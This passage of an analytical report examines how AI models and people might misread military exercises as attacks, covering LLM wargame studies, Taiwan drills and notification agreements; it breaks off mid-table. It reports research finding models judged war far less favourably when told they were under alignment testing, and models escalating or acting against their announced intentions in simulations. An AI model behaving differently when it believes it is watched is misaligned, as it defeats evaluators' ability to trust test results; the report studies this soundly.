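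The Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times asked two analysts for comment, neither of whom spoke for the government. Shen Yi of Fudan University called for mechanisms to keep technical failures from growing into security crises, and said these need not involve sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. An incident channel between the two armed forces would fit that description. Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, stressed the long-standing intelligence practice of checking information against several sources. China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington four days after the article appeared, and he and the US president were expected to discuss AI.

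If the boarding had gone ahead, Chinese officials would have had to decide why American troops had seized a ship over nuclear parts it was not carrying. A pretext would have seemed to them at least as believable as an honest mistake by a chatbot. The Americans might have struggled to imagine that anyone doubted their sincerity, as Jervis would have predicted.

### From cargoes to intentions

An analyst who asked a chatbot about a rival's exercise could produce a report with the same weakness. The chatbot might find one mention of field hospitals and one of cancelled leave, and conclude that an attack was likely. In the standard format, that conclusion would look the same as one based on a well-placed spy and a month of satellite images. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns of this risk in nuclear decisions, where AI may create false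 confidence in the information leaders use to understand a situation, even if only humans can order a launch.

Mistaking one object for another, such as training rounds for war ammunition, can also lead analysts to misread an exercise. Suppose war ammunition arrives before 95% of attacks and in 5% of exercises, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 19. Suppose also that a model reading delivery records recognises war ammunition 90% of the time, but mistakes training rounds for it 10% of the time. The model's report of war ammunition then has a likelihood ratio of only about 6. If one build-up in 200 precedes an attack, the report raises the chance of attack to 3%, while a reader who took the identification as certain would put it at almost 9%.

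A crisis makes such errors more likely to go unnoticed. During a war with Iran, American officers might have expected to find nuclear parts on a ship in the Middle East, and people check reports less carefully when they fit their expectations. Time pressure may also have mattered, although a ship is slow and aircraft can follow it, so the military could probably have waited for better evidence unless the ship was close to port. An army watching a large exercise in a neighboring country has less time to wait.

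But someone could have checked the ship's cargo by opening the containers. Developers can also test a chatbot on manifests of ships whose contents they know, and measure how often it reports nuclear parts that are not there. They have no comparable test for intentions, because the true intention is often unknown even afterwards.

Checking the facts was therefore enough to stop the boarding, but it might not be enough with an exercise. In January 1987, an Indian officer who checked whether Pakistan's southern reserve was still in the field would have found that it was. India misinterpreted what this meant. Officials also don't always face a single moment, like a boarding, that makes them look again. A government that misreads an exercise may cancel leave one day and move aircraft the next, and each step is small enough to take without rechecking the original report.

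## Experiments on language models and the people who use them

An analyst who asks a chatbot about a rival's exercise wants to know the rival's intention, which is harder to check than the Chinese ship's cargo. No public experiment seems to have given language models descriptions of real military build-ups and asked which were exercises. Researchers have tested models on related tasks, such as judging whether an incident was deliberate or predicting a rival's next move in a simulated crisis.

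### Accident or hostile act

In 2022, Joshua Kertzer and colleagues published an experiment in which people read about a military incident with an unclear cause and rated how likely it was that the other side had meant harm. The researchers varied whether the incident had killed anyone. Accidents can also kill people, so deaths are weak evidence of intent, but people who read about deaths were more likely to think the other side had meant harm. Discussion did not significantly weaken this bias, either in groups of equals or in groups where advisers counselled a leader.

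Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, reran the experiment with copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o in place of the participants, each playing a person described in the original survey. The human results came from 760 individuals, 406 groups of equals and 365 groups with a leader. Like the people, GPT-4o rated hostile intent as more likely after deaths when it answered alone or as a leader with advisers. In groups of equals, the effect appeared among people but was too small to distinguish from zero in GPT-4o. The transcripts suggest this was because the copies repeatedly cited the words "without further information" in the scenario as grounds for caution. In one group that read about deaths, every member who gave a rating called hostile intent "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

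Such caution would reduce false alarms but could also cause real attacks to be missed. The scenario has no correct answer, so the experiment shows how closely GPT-4o resembles people, not which of them judges better. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and although Zhu and colleagues tried the scenarios on 14 other models, they did so without the group discussions in which the caution appeared.

The copies also agreed with one another more than people did. In groups with a leader, the variance of their final ratings of hostile intent was 0.015 on a scale from zero to one, compared with 0.036 for people. The comparison covers only 77 of 274 eligible pairs of groups, mostly because many of the model's answers were incomplete or unclear. If the result holds more widely, an agency that asked five copies of one model for a second opinion would get little independent judgement.

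A model that rarely attributes malice may do so often once a text supplies a motive. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026) compares how people and models explain why someone reports colleagues for misconduct. When people described an insurance employee's motives in their own words, 8.5% to 16.3% of their answers mentioned a wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues. Google's Gemma 4 12B mentioned such a wish in at most 1% of its answers, but in 55% to 93% after the researchers added a sentence giving the employee a grudge. Adding a sentence about moving an armchair instead had almost no effect.

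Wu and Shi also used simple classifiers, trained to recognise each motive, to examine the model's internal activity. They found no sign that the model detected malice and then left it out of its answers. Four newer Claude models gave similarly charitable ratings in a related story about a doctor.

The result concerns whistleblowers rather than armies, but it suggests a test for warning systems. An intelligence file on a rival is full of motives, such as lost territory, old wars and recent threats. A model that rates a build-up as low risk from a two-paragraph description might rate the same build-up as high risk after reading the file. That would usually be a mistake, because a lasting grudge is present during every exercise as well as before an attack. The grudge belongs in the base rate, and counting it again as evidence about one build-up overstates the danger.

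### Predicting a rival's next move

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how well models understand an opponent over many turns. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers through 21 simulated crises, 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model assessed its rival's credibility, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that Payne scored from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores.

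| Model | Average error of its predictions | Typical direction of error | Predictions within 50 points | Rival's move at least 200 points higher than predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 points | Almost none | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 points | Underestimated the rival by 43 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 points | Overestimated the rival by 55 | 51% | 8% |

These figures are of little use for judging how well models tell exercises from attacks. Payne's scale puts "military posturing", which includes large-scale exercises, at 40 and a full-scale conventional assault at 80. A model that predicted an exercise when its rival launched an invasion would have been within 50 points, so its prediction would have counted as accurate in Payne's table. The average error mostly reflects mistakes about nuclear moves, which lie hundreds of points apart.

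The models' worst mistakes are more relevant because they came from trusting a rival's past restraint. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 usually did what it announced and held back, and it lost all four games against the other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, often by escalating sharply near the end. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11. Claude took GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as a sign that GPT-5.2's resolve "may be cracking". GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, Gemini noted that its rival's "crying wolf" might hide a real strike but still predicted only a threat.

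Israeli analysts made much the same error in October 1973, after three Egyptian build-ups had ended peacefully. In Payne's games, both sides knew the deadline, so the models had a reason to expect a change but gave it too little weight.

Models also had to interpret accidents. For moves at the nuclear level, the rules gave a 5% to 15% chance that a more extreme action would replace the chosen one. Only the side that made the move knew it was unintended. How a rival should interpret a sudden escalation depends on how often the other side has kept to its announcements. Suppose accidents happen 10% of the time. If a state also deliberately exceeds its announcements 10% of the time, the chance that a move beyond what it announced is an accident is a little more than half. If it deliberately exceeds them 70% of the time, that chance falls to about 14%.

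Accidents occurred in 86% of the games, and Payne found that opponents could not tell them from deliberate moves. When Claude deliberately went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 made the opposite error and blamed poor self-control. Payne calls this projection, because GPT-5.2 valued consistency and did not consider that a rival might choose to be inconsistent.

Payne's design limits what the games can show about warning. A side gained territory by choosing a more escalatory move than its rival, so the rules rewarded aggression. In the scenario about fear of a first strike, the prompt stated that the models had credible evidence of an imminent nuclear attack, so they had to decide how to respond but not whether the threat was real. With only 21 games, the differences between models are also uncertain, and the companies have since released newer models.

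### From the 2024 wargames to later models

Researchers had begun putting language models into wargames a few years earlier. Payne summarises two influential studies from 2024. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a crisis between the United States and China. The models were more aggressive than the experts, changed their answers a great deal when the scenario was reframed, and could not represent meaningful differences between opponents. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes another study, in which none of the models de-escalated over the course of a simulation and all were prone to arms races.

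Later models reason more elaborately about their opponents, but they do not consistently escalate less. In Payne's games, no model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, and tactical nuclear strikes occurred in 95% of the games.

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025) also found that models' advice can depend on which country they are advising. They often recommended less escalatory actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. If the same bias affected predictions, models would tend to underrate the danger of a Russian build-up and overrate that of an American exercise. This is a guess, because the benchmark tested recommendations rather than predictions.

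The language of the question can also affect a model's advice. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a rival that could not retaliate. A launch guaranteed victory, but in the scenario below the country was already winning and did not need to launch. Each figure comes from about 30 runs.

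| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |

Touchent then gave Claude Sonnet an English prompt that told it to reason in either English or Japanese. It launched in 93% of runs when reasoning in English and 37% when reasoning in Japanese. The English figure is far above the 40% in the table, so the instruction to reason in a given language itself changed the model's behaviour greatly. Payne's earlier study, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), found that a border conflict described in French drew more escalation than scenarios in English. In Touchent's test, however, French made Claude Sonnet more restrained and Gemini Pro less restrained, so a finding about one model and language may not hold for another.

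If allies share a model, headquarters in Tokyo and Washington could give it the same evidence in different languages about a build-up and receive different advice. But Touchent's models chose whether to launch, and nobody has shown that language changes how models interpret troop movements to the same degree.

### Forecasting a war from the news

The 2026 war with Iran let researchers test models on a real crisis that was not in their training data. For *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) picked 11 moments between 27 February, the day before the first American and Israeli strikes, and 6 March. For each, they gave models only the news published by then and asked questions about what would follow, 42 of which they could later check. Some models predicted escalation before the fighting began. The models were more reliable on economics and logistics than on political signals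 between several governments.

This is encouraging for software that tracks fuel and ammunition, but less so for judging what a leader intends. The study also covers only a war that happened, so it does not measure false alarms.

Testing models on older crises is harder. Any large model's training data will include accounts of October 1973 and Able Archer, so the model may recall the outcome instead of working it out. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) tested whether instructions can prevent this. It gave nine models 470 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known, and told them to use only what was known before a given date. It then compared questions settled before each model's training data ended with questions settled afterwards. The instruction did not make the models forecast as they would if they did not know the answer.

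Models may also answer differently when told that they are being tested. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war, given forecasts of its success, casualties, cost and public support. Half the prompts began with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values". Average willingness was 20.7 without the sentence and 7.3 with it, and it fell for all 20 models. For Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, it fell from 26.8 to 0.06.

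The sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest effect on 17 models without it, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on 12 when it was included. A similar shift in a warning system would be hard to notice. If a model became less suspicious whenever it recognised a test, it would raise fewer false alarms in tests than in use. It would also miss more attacks in tests, but the developers might not see this. Chupilkin measured willingness to start a war, so researchers would still have to check whether judgements about a rival shift in the same way.

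Most of these experiments test what a model would do, not how it interprets events. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, ran 90 simulated crises to see whether three models would attack civilian targets, and all three did. This matters for targeting, but a measure of aggression doesn't show how often a model would mistake an exercise for an attack, because a model can act recklessly after reading the evidence correctly or cautiously after misreading it.

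### An AI in Russia's place

*Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) describes a wargame that the National Security Institute at George Mason University held in November 2025 to test whether a chatbot could play a believable adversary. Fifteen NATO defence attachés and senior military representatives played against ChatGPT 4.0, which played Russia. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform, with a naval escort, in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard. The NATO players had to decide whether this was civilian infrastructure, a commercial venture or a military encroachment. The game lasted five turns, which represented about 24 hours.

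The chatbot combined armed coast guard ships, legal claims, an oil export ban, staged media footage and undersea operations that Russia could deny. Participants and outside experts on Russia recognised much of this, but the experts found the chatbot too logical. It never made a nuclear threat and never reacted out of proportion to NATO's actions, partly because the prompt penalised escalation.

They noticed another omission that matters more for exercises. The chatbot's answers lacked the deep suspicion that the experts consider central to Russian strategic culture, in which even well-meant Western actions look hostile. A NATO planner who asked such a model how Moscow would see a forthcoming exercise could get a reassuring answer, because the model would leave out the suspicion that makes misreading likely. A chatbot like this one might not have predicted that Soviet air forces would raise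 their readiness around Able Archer.

The prompt could describe that suspicion, and Wolfe recommends adding a profile of the leadership. But designers would then have to decide how suspicious to make the chatbot, and its answer about an exercise would largely reflect that decision. Wolfe's evidence also comes from a single game, judged by the opinions of participants and experts, so it shows that the method can work but not how closely the chatbot resembles the Russian government.

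### When people follow the advice

The chatbot also affected the attachés in that game. Some said that its fast replies put them under constant pressure and made them keep reassessing the risk of escalation. They found it hard to interpret Russia's intentions because the chatbot described what its moves would achieve without explaining why it had chosen them. If a real headquarters used an AI adviser with the same two traits, it would have less time to question the advice and less information to judge it by.

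In a simulated flight task, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) compared people who had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid with people who had none. The people with the aid missed events that it failed to point out. They also followed its wrong recommendations when other instruments, which they knew to be reliable, contradicted it. In a warning centre, the first error would lead to missed attacks and the second to false alarms. A better system would make fewer mistakes, but it would also give people less practice at catching them.

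People can also trust a machine too little. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, 2024) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. People's use of the advice also depended on how difficult the task was and how competent the adviser was said to be.

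This suggests that a short introduction to AI could be worse than none, if it moves officers from mild distrust to uncritical trust. But the study compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so it cannot show how a course would affect trust. Its participants were members of the public, and identifying one aircraft is much simpler than judging a build-up over several weeks.

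Chatbots may encourage trust in ways that older aids did not. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, warn that a system that converses in ordinary language and handles many tasks leads people to treat it as a companion and use it for jobs nobody has tested it on. They list early warning of preparations for war among the proposed uses of military AI, and argue that tools that predict human behaviour need extra scrutiny. An officer who has found a chatbot good at summarising reports all year may naturally trust its opinion about an attack too, but that trust is unjustified, because the chatbot has probably never been tested on that question.

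### The missing experiment

A direct test would use real build-ups. Researchers would turn each into a series of dated files containing what an observer could have known at the time, such as troop counts, train movements, official announcements and the location of field hospitals. Models and intelligence officers would read the files in order and estimate the chance of an attack after each one. Some build-ups would come from exercises, of which historians have documented hundreds from the Cold War alone. Others would come from attacks, including those on Czechoslovakia in 1968, Israel in October 1973 and Ukraine in 2022. Researchers would leave out build-ups that ended quietly for unknown reasons.

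To disguise the real crises, the files would need new names, dates and units and an altered map. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a test of political bias, is a small precedent, with 150 items per model that have the names masked. Masking names may not be enough, because a canal, a holy day and a neighbour announcing the release of its reservists would still point to 1973. Researchers could ask each model to guess the real crisis and discard any file it recognised. They could also add events from after the model's training data ended, although these include few attacks.

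A disguise also removes useful information. An analyst in 2021 knew that Russia had seized Crimea under cover of an exercise, and a fair test must give the reader equivalent information. The file could include a neutral summary, such as "this state has held 40 large exercises near the border and attacked during one of them". Varying that summary would show whether models and officers use base rates properly. None of the experiments above measures this.

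The hardest choice is what proportion of the files should end in an attack. If half did, readers would learn to expect one, and the test would be a poor guide to their performance in a normal year. At a realistic rate of 1 in 200, three hundred officers reading 20 files each would make 6,000 judgements, only 30 of them about attacks. If the officers recognised 21 of the 30, their true success rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 52% to 83%. Models can read far more files, but the small number of historical attacks would limit their results too.

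Researchers should also avoid reducing the results to one accuracy score. Forecasters are often judged by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where lower is better. If 1 case in 200 is an attack, a forecaster who ignored the files and always answered 0.5% would score 0.0050. The system in this report's first example, which flags 95% of attacks and 5% of exercises, would score 0.0046 if it stated its probabilities correctly. The scores are close, although the first forecaster never gives a warning and the system detects nearly every attack. Reporting misses and false alarms separately would show the difference.

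Researchers could use the same files to test several suspected weaknesses. Half could mention that the reader's own side was holding a large exercise nearby, which should make the rival's precautions less alarming, as it should have for India in 1987. Models could read the files in English, Russian and Chinese, with and without a notice that this is a test.

For the officers, the key comparison would be between reading the evidence alone and reading it with a model's advice, some of it deliberately wrong. Suppose officers changed their minds to agree with the model 60% of the time when it was right and 55% of the time when it was wrong. They would be following it almost regardless of whether it was right, and a warning centre would be mistaken to count them as an independent check. If the figures were 60% and 10%, the officers would be catching most of the errors. Researchers could then repeat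 the test with a time limit, since a real build-up may leave officers only hours to decide whether to trust the model.

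## Chinese exercises around Taiwan and shrinking warning time

Taiwan's armed forces face that kind of time pressure several times a month. China, which claims the self-governing island and has never renounced the use of force to take it, holds three or four "joint combat readiness patrols" around Taiwan each month, according to Taipei Times (2024). It has also held a series of large exercises there since August 2022. Taiwanese and American commanders fear that a patrol or exercise could turn into an attack with little visible change, and both governments are building AI tools that they hope will give them earlier warning.

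### The exercises since 2022

China held the first of these exercises in August 2022, when Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. Taiwan's Ministry of National Defense links each exercise up to April 2025 with a political event such as this visit in its *ROC National Defense Report 2025* (2025). China first used the name Joint Sword in April 2023, after Taiwan's president met Pelosi's successor as speaker in the United States.

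The table covers the exercises since 2024. The first four rows come from the ministry's report, the fifth from *Creeping Closer* by Reed, Connell and Walberg, and the last from AsiaOne's *China stages unannounced Pacific drills in 'silent intimidation' of Taiwan, officials say* (2026).

| Exercise | Occasion | Notice | Length | What it rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Sword-2024A, May 2024 | President Lai Ching-te's inauguration | None in advance | Two days | Blockade, control of air and sea |
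| Joint Sword-2024B, October 2024 | Lai's National Day speech | None in advance | One day | Blockade |
| Unnamed, December 2024 | Lai's stops in Hawaii and Guam | Never announced | Four days | Closing sea and air routes |
| Strait Thunder-2025A, April 2025 | Lai's plan against Chinese threats | None in advance, and no name on the first day | Two days | Blockade, seizing ships, precision strikes |
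| Justice Mission 2025, December 2025 | US arms sale worth $11.1 billion | Same morning | Two days of heavy activity, three officially | Blockade, strikes, hunting submarines |
| Unnamed, November 2026 | Coming international meetings, according to Taiwanese officials | Never announced | Early November, with about 70 ships still out on the 13th | Attacks on cities and other armed forces |

On the first day of Justice Mission, Taiwan counted 89 aircraft and 28 ships. The next day, China fired 27 rockets into the sea north and south of the island. Taiwanese media reported that ten landed within 24 nautical miles of the coast, closer than in any earlier live-fire exercise. China announced the end of the exercise a day after its warning zones had expired, and Reed and colleagues could not tell why. An observer checking whether the exercise ended on time would have had to choose between the expiry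 of the zones and the announcement.

Chinese state media called Justice Mission a "cold start", but Taiwan's intelligence services had noticed unusual activity several days earlier. Focus Taiwan's *China may hold large-scale drill by year-end* reports that on 3 December Taiwan's intelligence chief, Tsai Ming-yen, told legislators that China might well hold a large drill before the end of the year, because its forces routinely test their readiness in November and December. This was a good forecast of an exercise, but it would have been just as reasonable if China had been planning to attack that month under cover of its usual drills.

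The November 2026 activity is harder to classify. A Taiwanese security official told Reuters that China had massed more than 100 vessels in the region, more than it did for Justice Mission. The official also said that a submarine had launched an intercontinental ballistic missile from the Yellow Sea into the Chinese mainland. The 100 vessels were spread over a wider area than the 28 counted around Taiwan in December 2025, so the two figures aren't comparable. China said only that its aircraft carrier was on "routine" exercises.

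The official took the presence of ships from three regional commands as a sign that China was combining its fleets into one force for distant operations. In *What China’s Recent Military Surge Was—and Wasn’t*, Yang (2026) thinks the surge was probably several overlapping operations. Jervis's hypothesis that observers see too much coordination in a rival's behaviour supports Yang's reading, although China has reasons to practise joint operations. A warning program that added three unconnected deployments together would wrongly report one very large exercise.

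### How an exercise could become an attack

In 2025 the ministry described four ways Chinese forces could go from training to combat, according to Taipei Times (2025). They could hold drills close to Taiwan or its outlying islands, practise strikes during long-range patrols, declare no-sail zones for live fire or a blockade, or send coast guard and militia vessels to board or obstruct ships near Taiwan's ports. China has already done or rehearsed nearly all of this in exercises that ended peacefully, so the list gives few signs that would distinguish an attack from another exercise.

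Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands American forces in the Pacific, told a technology conference in February 2024 that China would soon have a force large enough for a major operation at sea "under a fig-leaf of exercise", as reported in Breaking Defense's *‘Constant stare’* (2024). A year later he said China was very close to that point, and that the "fig leaf of an exercise could very well hide operational warning", according to Taipei Times (2025).

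Large exercises shorten warning time because the attacker has already completed most of the visible preparation. Suppose an attack needs 200 ships at sea and 40 can leave port each day. If 30 ships are out on an ordinary day, the other 170 need more than four days to sail, and their departure stands out. If an exercise has already put 120 ships at sea, the remaining 80 need two days, and their departure looks like a second wave of the exercise.

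This applies much better to a blockade or a missile strike than to an invasion. The ministry's report estimates that an invasion would take about 100,000 troops, who would have to board ships and aircraft. The exercises around the island have mostly rehearsed blockades and strikes, which need no landing force. But China also practises landings on its own coast, and these drills have grown. Paparo said its summer exercise involved one brigade in 2021, six in 2022 and 42 in 2024, along with 150 naval vessels and 200 assault craft, according to Defense One (2025). An analysis described in The Maritime Executive's *China's Naval Drills Show Growing Focus on Capturing Taiwan* (2026) found the landing drills of autumn 2025 more realistic than earlier ones, including in the distances between exercise sites. If China wanted to hide preparations for an invasion, landing drills on the mainland would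 probably hide them better than a two-day drill around Taiwan.

Taiwan's defence minister, Wellington Koo, told parliament in March 2025 that turning drills into an attack "doesn't take as much time as we imagined", The Independent reported. Reuters' *Taiwan says warning time for any China attack is shortening* (2026) quoted him again on the subject in June 2026, during five days of drills to test whether Taiwan's forces could respond at once. Neither Koo nor Paparo has published a figure for how much warning remains. Both were asking for money or new equipment in these years, which gave them a reason to stress the danger, but Chinese activity has grown. Chinese military aircraft flew about 3,760 sorties around Taiwan in 2025, up from about 3,060 in 2024, according to Taiwan News.

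Paparo calls the exercises "rehearsals" for forced unification. He is probably right, but as with Hamas's exercises, rehearsals do not show whether anyone will order the attack. He came close to saying this in December 2026, when he suggested that China's declaration of readiness to attack would be "more or less a political declaration" (Altman, 2026, *China’s Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing*).

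### What each side uses AI for

In 2024, Paparo proposed watching Chinese forces with large numbers of cheap drones and robot ships and using AI to search the results for anomalies. He said analysts can no longer work out a rival's intentions from how its forces are arranged, so they must "go deeper". The sensors he asked for would mostly observe that arrangement in more detail, which would help if they could detect, for example, which ships are loading live missiles.

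By April 2026, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command had AI assistants for its shared picture of where forces are and was working with the Defense Intelligence Agency on a machine-assisted intelligence database, according to *U.S. Indo-Pacific Command Posture* (Paparo, 2026). American forces also use the Maven Smart System. The posture statement says that in a crisis they will act faster than any adversary "to obtain first mover advantage while mitigating the risk of miscalculation", but it doesn't explain how they would do both. In 2024 Paparo, who heads the command, valued early warning because it gave political leaders more time to decide, but a force that wants to move first may use up that time.

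Taiwan is at an earlier stage. Its Ministry of National Defense, in *Key Points of National Defense Policy* (2025), says that AI speeds up intelligence analysis and early warning, and that private firms would build prototypes for recognising objects in satellite images in 2026. In November 2025, Koo said the military's new AI office was still in a trial phase, TVBS News reported. The National Security Bureau has also used generative AI to predict personnel appointments in Beijing, with what its director called "remarkably high accuracy", though Taipei Times (2024) gives no figures. The bureau can check these predictions within months because appointments are announced, but an attack that China has considered and postponed may never become public.

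Taiwan's coast guard counted 244 Chinese coast guard, research and other ships near the island in July 2026, up from 55 in June, according to Taipei Times (2026). Any program that compared the two months would have raised an alarm, but analysts thought the ships were partly there to map the sea for submarine warfare, which is neither an exercise nor the start of an attack. CNA's *‘Extraordinary confluence’* (2026) adds that China's various moves that summer were not necessarily coordinated.

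China has to interpret exercises too. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command held more than 100 joint exercises in 2025. In recent ones, troops have practiced defending against an amphibious landing and fired American anti-ship missiles from Australia, both of which would be useful in a war over Taiwan. A Chinese warning system that mistook 5% of such exercises for attack preparations would raise about five false alarms a year. If its designers were more worried about missing an attack and it flagged 20%, it would raise about 20. The United States and China have some agreements to notify each other of military activity, but Taiwan is not a party to them.

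Little is publicly known about the software China uses for this. Paparo calls China's military a "fast follower" in AI and worries that it could build a better "AI-powered headquarters" than his own, according to The Washington Times (2026). More is known about China's defences against nuclear attack. Andrew Erickson (2025), summarising a Pentagon report, describes satellites and radars that could let China launch a counterstrike before incoming missiles land. These sensors detect missiles in flight, so ships on exercise would not set them off, but a missile test during an exercise could.

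### Phua's argument about warning and understanding

Dennis Phua, then an incoming master's student in strategic studies in Singapore, writes in RSIS's *AI and Military Decision-Making* (2026) that governments could plausibly read China's Joint Sword-2024A exercise as political signalling, coercion, deterrence or preparation for war. AI can detect and classify movements in seconds, but leaders still need time to weigh these explanations, consult allies and consider how the other side will see their response. Phua concludes that leaders can receive a warning before they understand what it means.

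The gap is dangerous because a leader who does not know what an exercise means can still decide that a limited precaution is safer than doing nothing. The rival sees the precaution and reacts, and the leader then has to interpret that reaction as well as the original exercise. This can happen even if the software makes no errors and a person approves every step, so rules about reliability and human control would not prevent it.

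Phua proposes four questions to ask before acting on an AI-enabled warning. Can others see the response? Can the government reverse it if the assessment changes? Does it create commitments that are hard to undo? Does it narrow later options before anyone knows what is happening? The table applies these questions to some of Taiwan's possible responses. The answers are rough judgements, not Phua's.

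| Response | Visible? | Reversible? | Binding? | Narrows options? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aim a satellite at a port | No | Yes | No | No |
| Open a crisis centre | Barely | Yes | No | No |
| Move troops into position with live ammunition | Yes | Within days | No | A little, since accidents become likelier |
| Call up reservists | Yes | Slowly | Partly | Somewhat |
| Announce that an attack is coming | Yes | Hardly | Yes | Yes |

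Phua acknowledges that he has no case in which an AI alert caused this problem. His historical examples are a false Soviet missile warning in 1983 and a Norwegian rocket that worried Russia in 1995. Both involved apparent missile attacks, which left leaders only minutes to respond, while an exercise usually leaves more time. His argument is still persuasive because Pakistan and India went through the same steps in 1986–87 without any AI.

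He also accepts that delay may sometimes be the greater risk, and Taiwan has good reason to think so. A six-hour pause to check the evidence would use 8% of a three-day warning but half of a twelve-hour one. Israel's last firm warning in 1973 came too late for it to call up its reserves before the attack.

Visibility can also be an advantage, because the ministry says its forces respond to Chinese drills partly to deter an attack, and measures that nobody sees can't deter anyone. The two arguments conflict less for the measures in the first two rows of the table, which Taiwan can take at once on weak evidence. For the others, whether visibility helps depends on whether it is more likely to deter China or alarm it, and an alert about Chinese ships contains no information about that.

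### Two systems that watch each other

Software on both sides could run through Phua's sequence much faster. In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, Red starts an exercise near Blue with no plan to attack. Each country has a program that estimates the chance that the other will attack, starting at 1 in 200, and rules that trigger a response when the estimate rises, without anyone's approval. Both programs treat each new sign as four times as likely to appear when an attack is coming as when one isn't.

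| Round | Blue's estimate of a Red attack | Blue's automatic response | Red's estimate of a Blue attack | Red's automatic response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | Troops take up positions with live ammunition | 2.0% | More ships sail |
| 2 | 7.4% | Aircraft disperse | 7.4% | Missile units leave their bases |
| 3 | 24% | Reservists report for duty | 24% | Airspace closes to civilians |
| 4 | 56% | The navy leaves port | 56% | Forces prepare to strike first |

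After four rounds, both programs estimate that an attack is more likely than not. Like India in 1987, they observed the other side's moves correctly but gave too much weight to reactions they had caused themselves. If each program had treated those reactions as only 1.1 times as likely before an attack as when no attack was coming, Blue's estimate would have reached 2.6% and Red's 0.7%.

A human check would work best before Blue's first visible response, when there is only one ambiguous sign to discuss. In the second round, an officer could still ask whether Red's ships had sailed because of Blue's troops. By the fourth, the officer would have to argue against a long list of accurate reports. If officers noticed the loop 60% of the time in the second round, 40% in the third and 20% in the fourth, they would miss it in all three rounds about one time in five, and more often if they tended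 to accept the program's assessments.

A cap on automatic responses could stop the loop even if no one noticed it. If Blue's program could order only measures that Red cannot see, Red's program would have nothing new to score, so its estimate would stay at 0.5% and Blue's would stop at 2.0%. Blue could do this without Red's agreement. A looser cap could let the troops take up positions but require a person to approve anything further. If that person refused, the loop would stop with Blue at 7.4% and Red at 2.0%. If Red really was attacking, either cap would delay Blue's response by the time approval took.

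Taiwan's actual policy resembles the looser cap, although people carry it out. According to the Ministry of National Defense's *Enemy Threats and R.O.C. Armed Forces Preparedness* (2025), Taiwan's armed forces open a response centre and send out units with live ammunition whenever China announces a drill or takes coercive action without notice. Separate alert levels govern stronger steps. During Justice Mission, Taiwan announced a high alert at 10 a.m., a little over two hours after China announced the exercise. China added three warning zones after its first announcement, but Reed and colleagues do not connect them with Taiwan's alert.

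In June 2026 a Chinese government spokesperson said Taiwan's readiness drills showed "malicious intent to seek independence by force". This public accusation is weak evidence of what Chinese analysts believe. Taiwan responds to every Chinese drill in the same way, so anyone who knows the policy should consider the response about equally likely whether or not Taiwan plans to attack. A Chinese program trained on past exercises could learn this, but one that adds points for troops with live ammunition would raise its estimate of an attack every time.

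## Notification and other confidence-building measures for automated analysis

A known policy makes Taiwan's deployments easier to interpret, and governments can make their exercises easier to interpret by announcing them in advance. European states have exchanged such announcements since the 1970s, and in the late 1980s Washington and Moscow agreed to exchange some about their nuclear forces. Diplomats wrote these rules for human readers, but warning software could use the announcements too.

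### European rules since 1975

In 1975, 35 countries signed the Helsinki Final Act, which asked governments to announce their largest manoeuvres in Europe three weeks ahead. The commitment was political and had no legal force. On Soviet territory it covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep along the European borders. The Stockholm Document of 1986 extended the rules to the Ural Mountains, and the Vienna Document of 1990 and its later revisions lowered the thresholds for notification. The table draws on the U.S. Department of State's *Document of The Stockholm Conference* and Anthony's *Confidence- and security-building measures in Europe*, which describes the latest version of the Vienna Document, from 2011.

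| Agreement | Advance notice | A government must announce an exercise with | It must invite observers to an exercise with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helsinki, 1975 | 21 days | More than 25,000 troops | No requirement |
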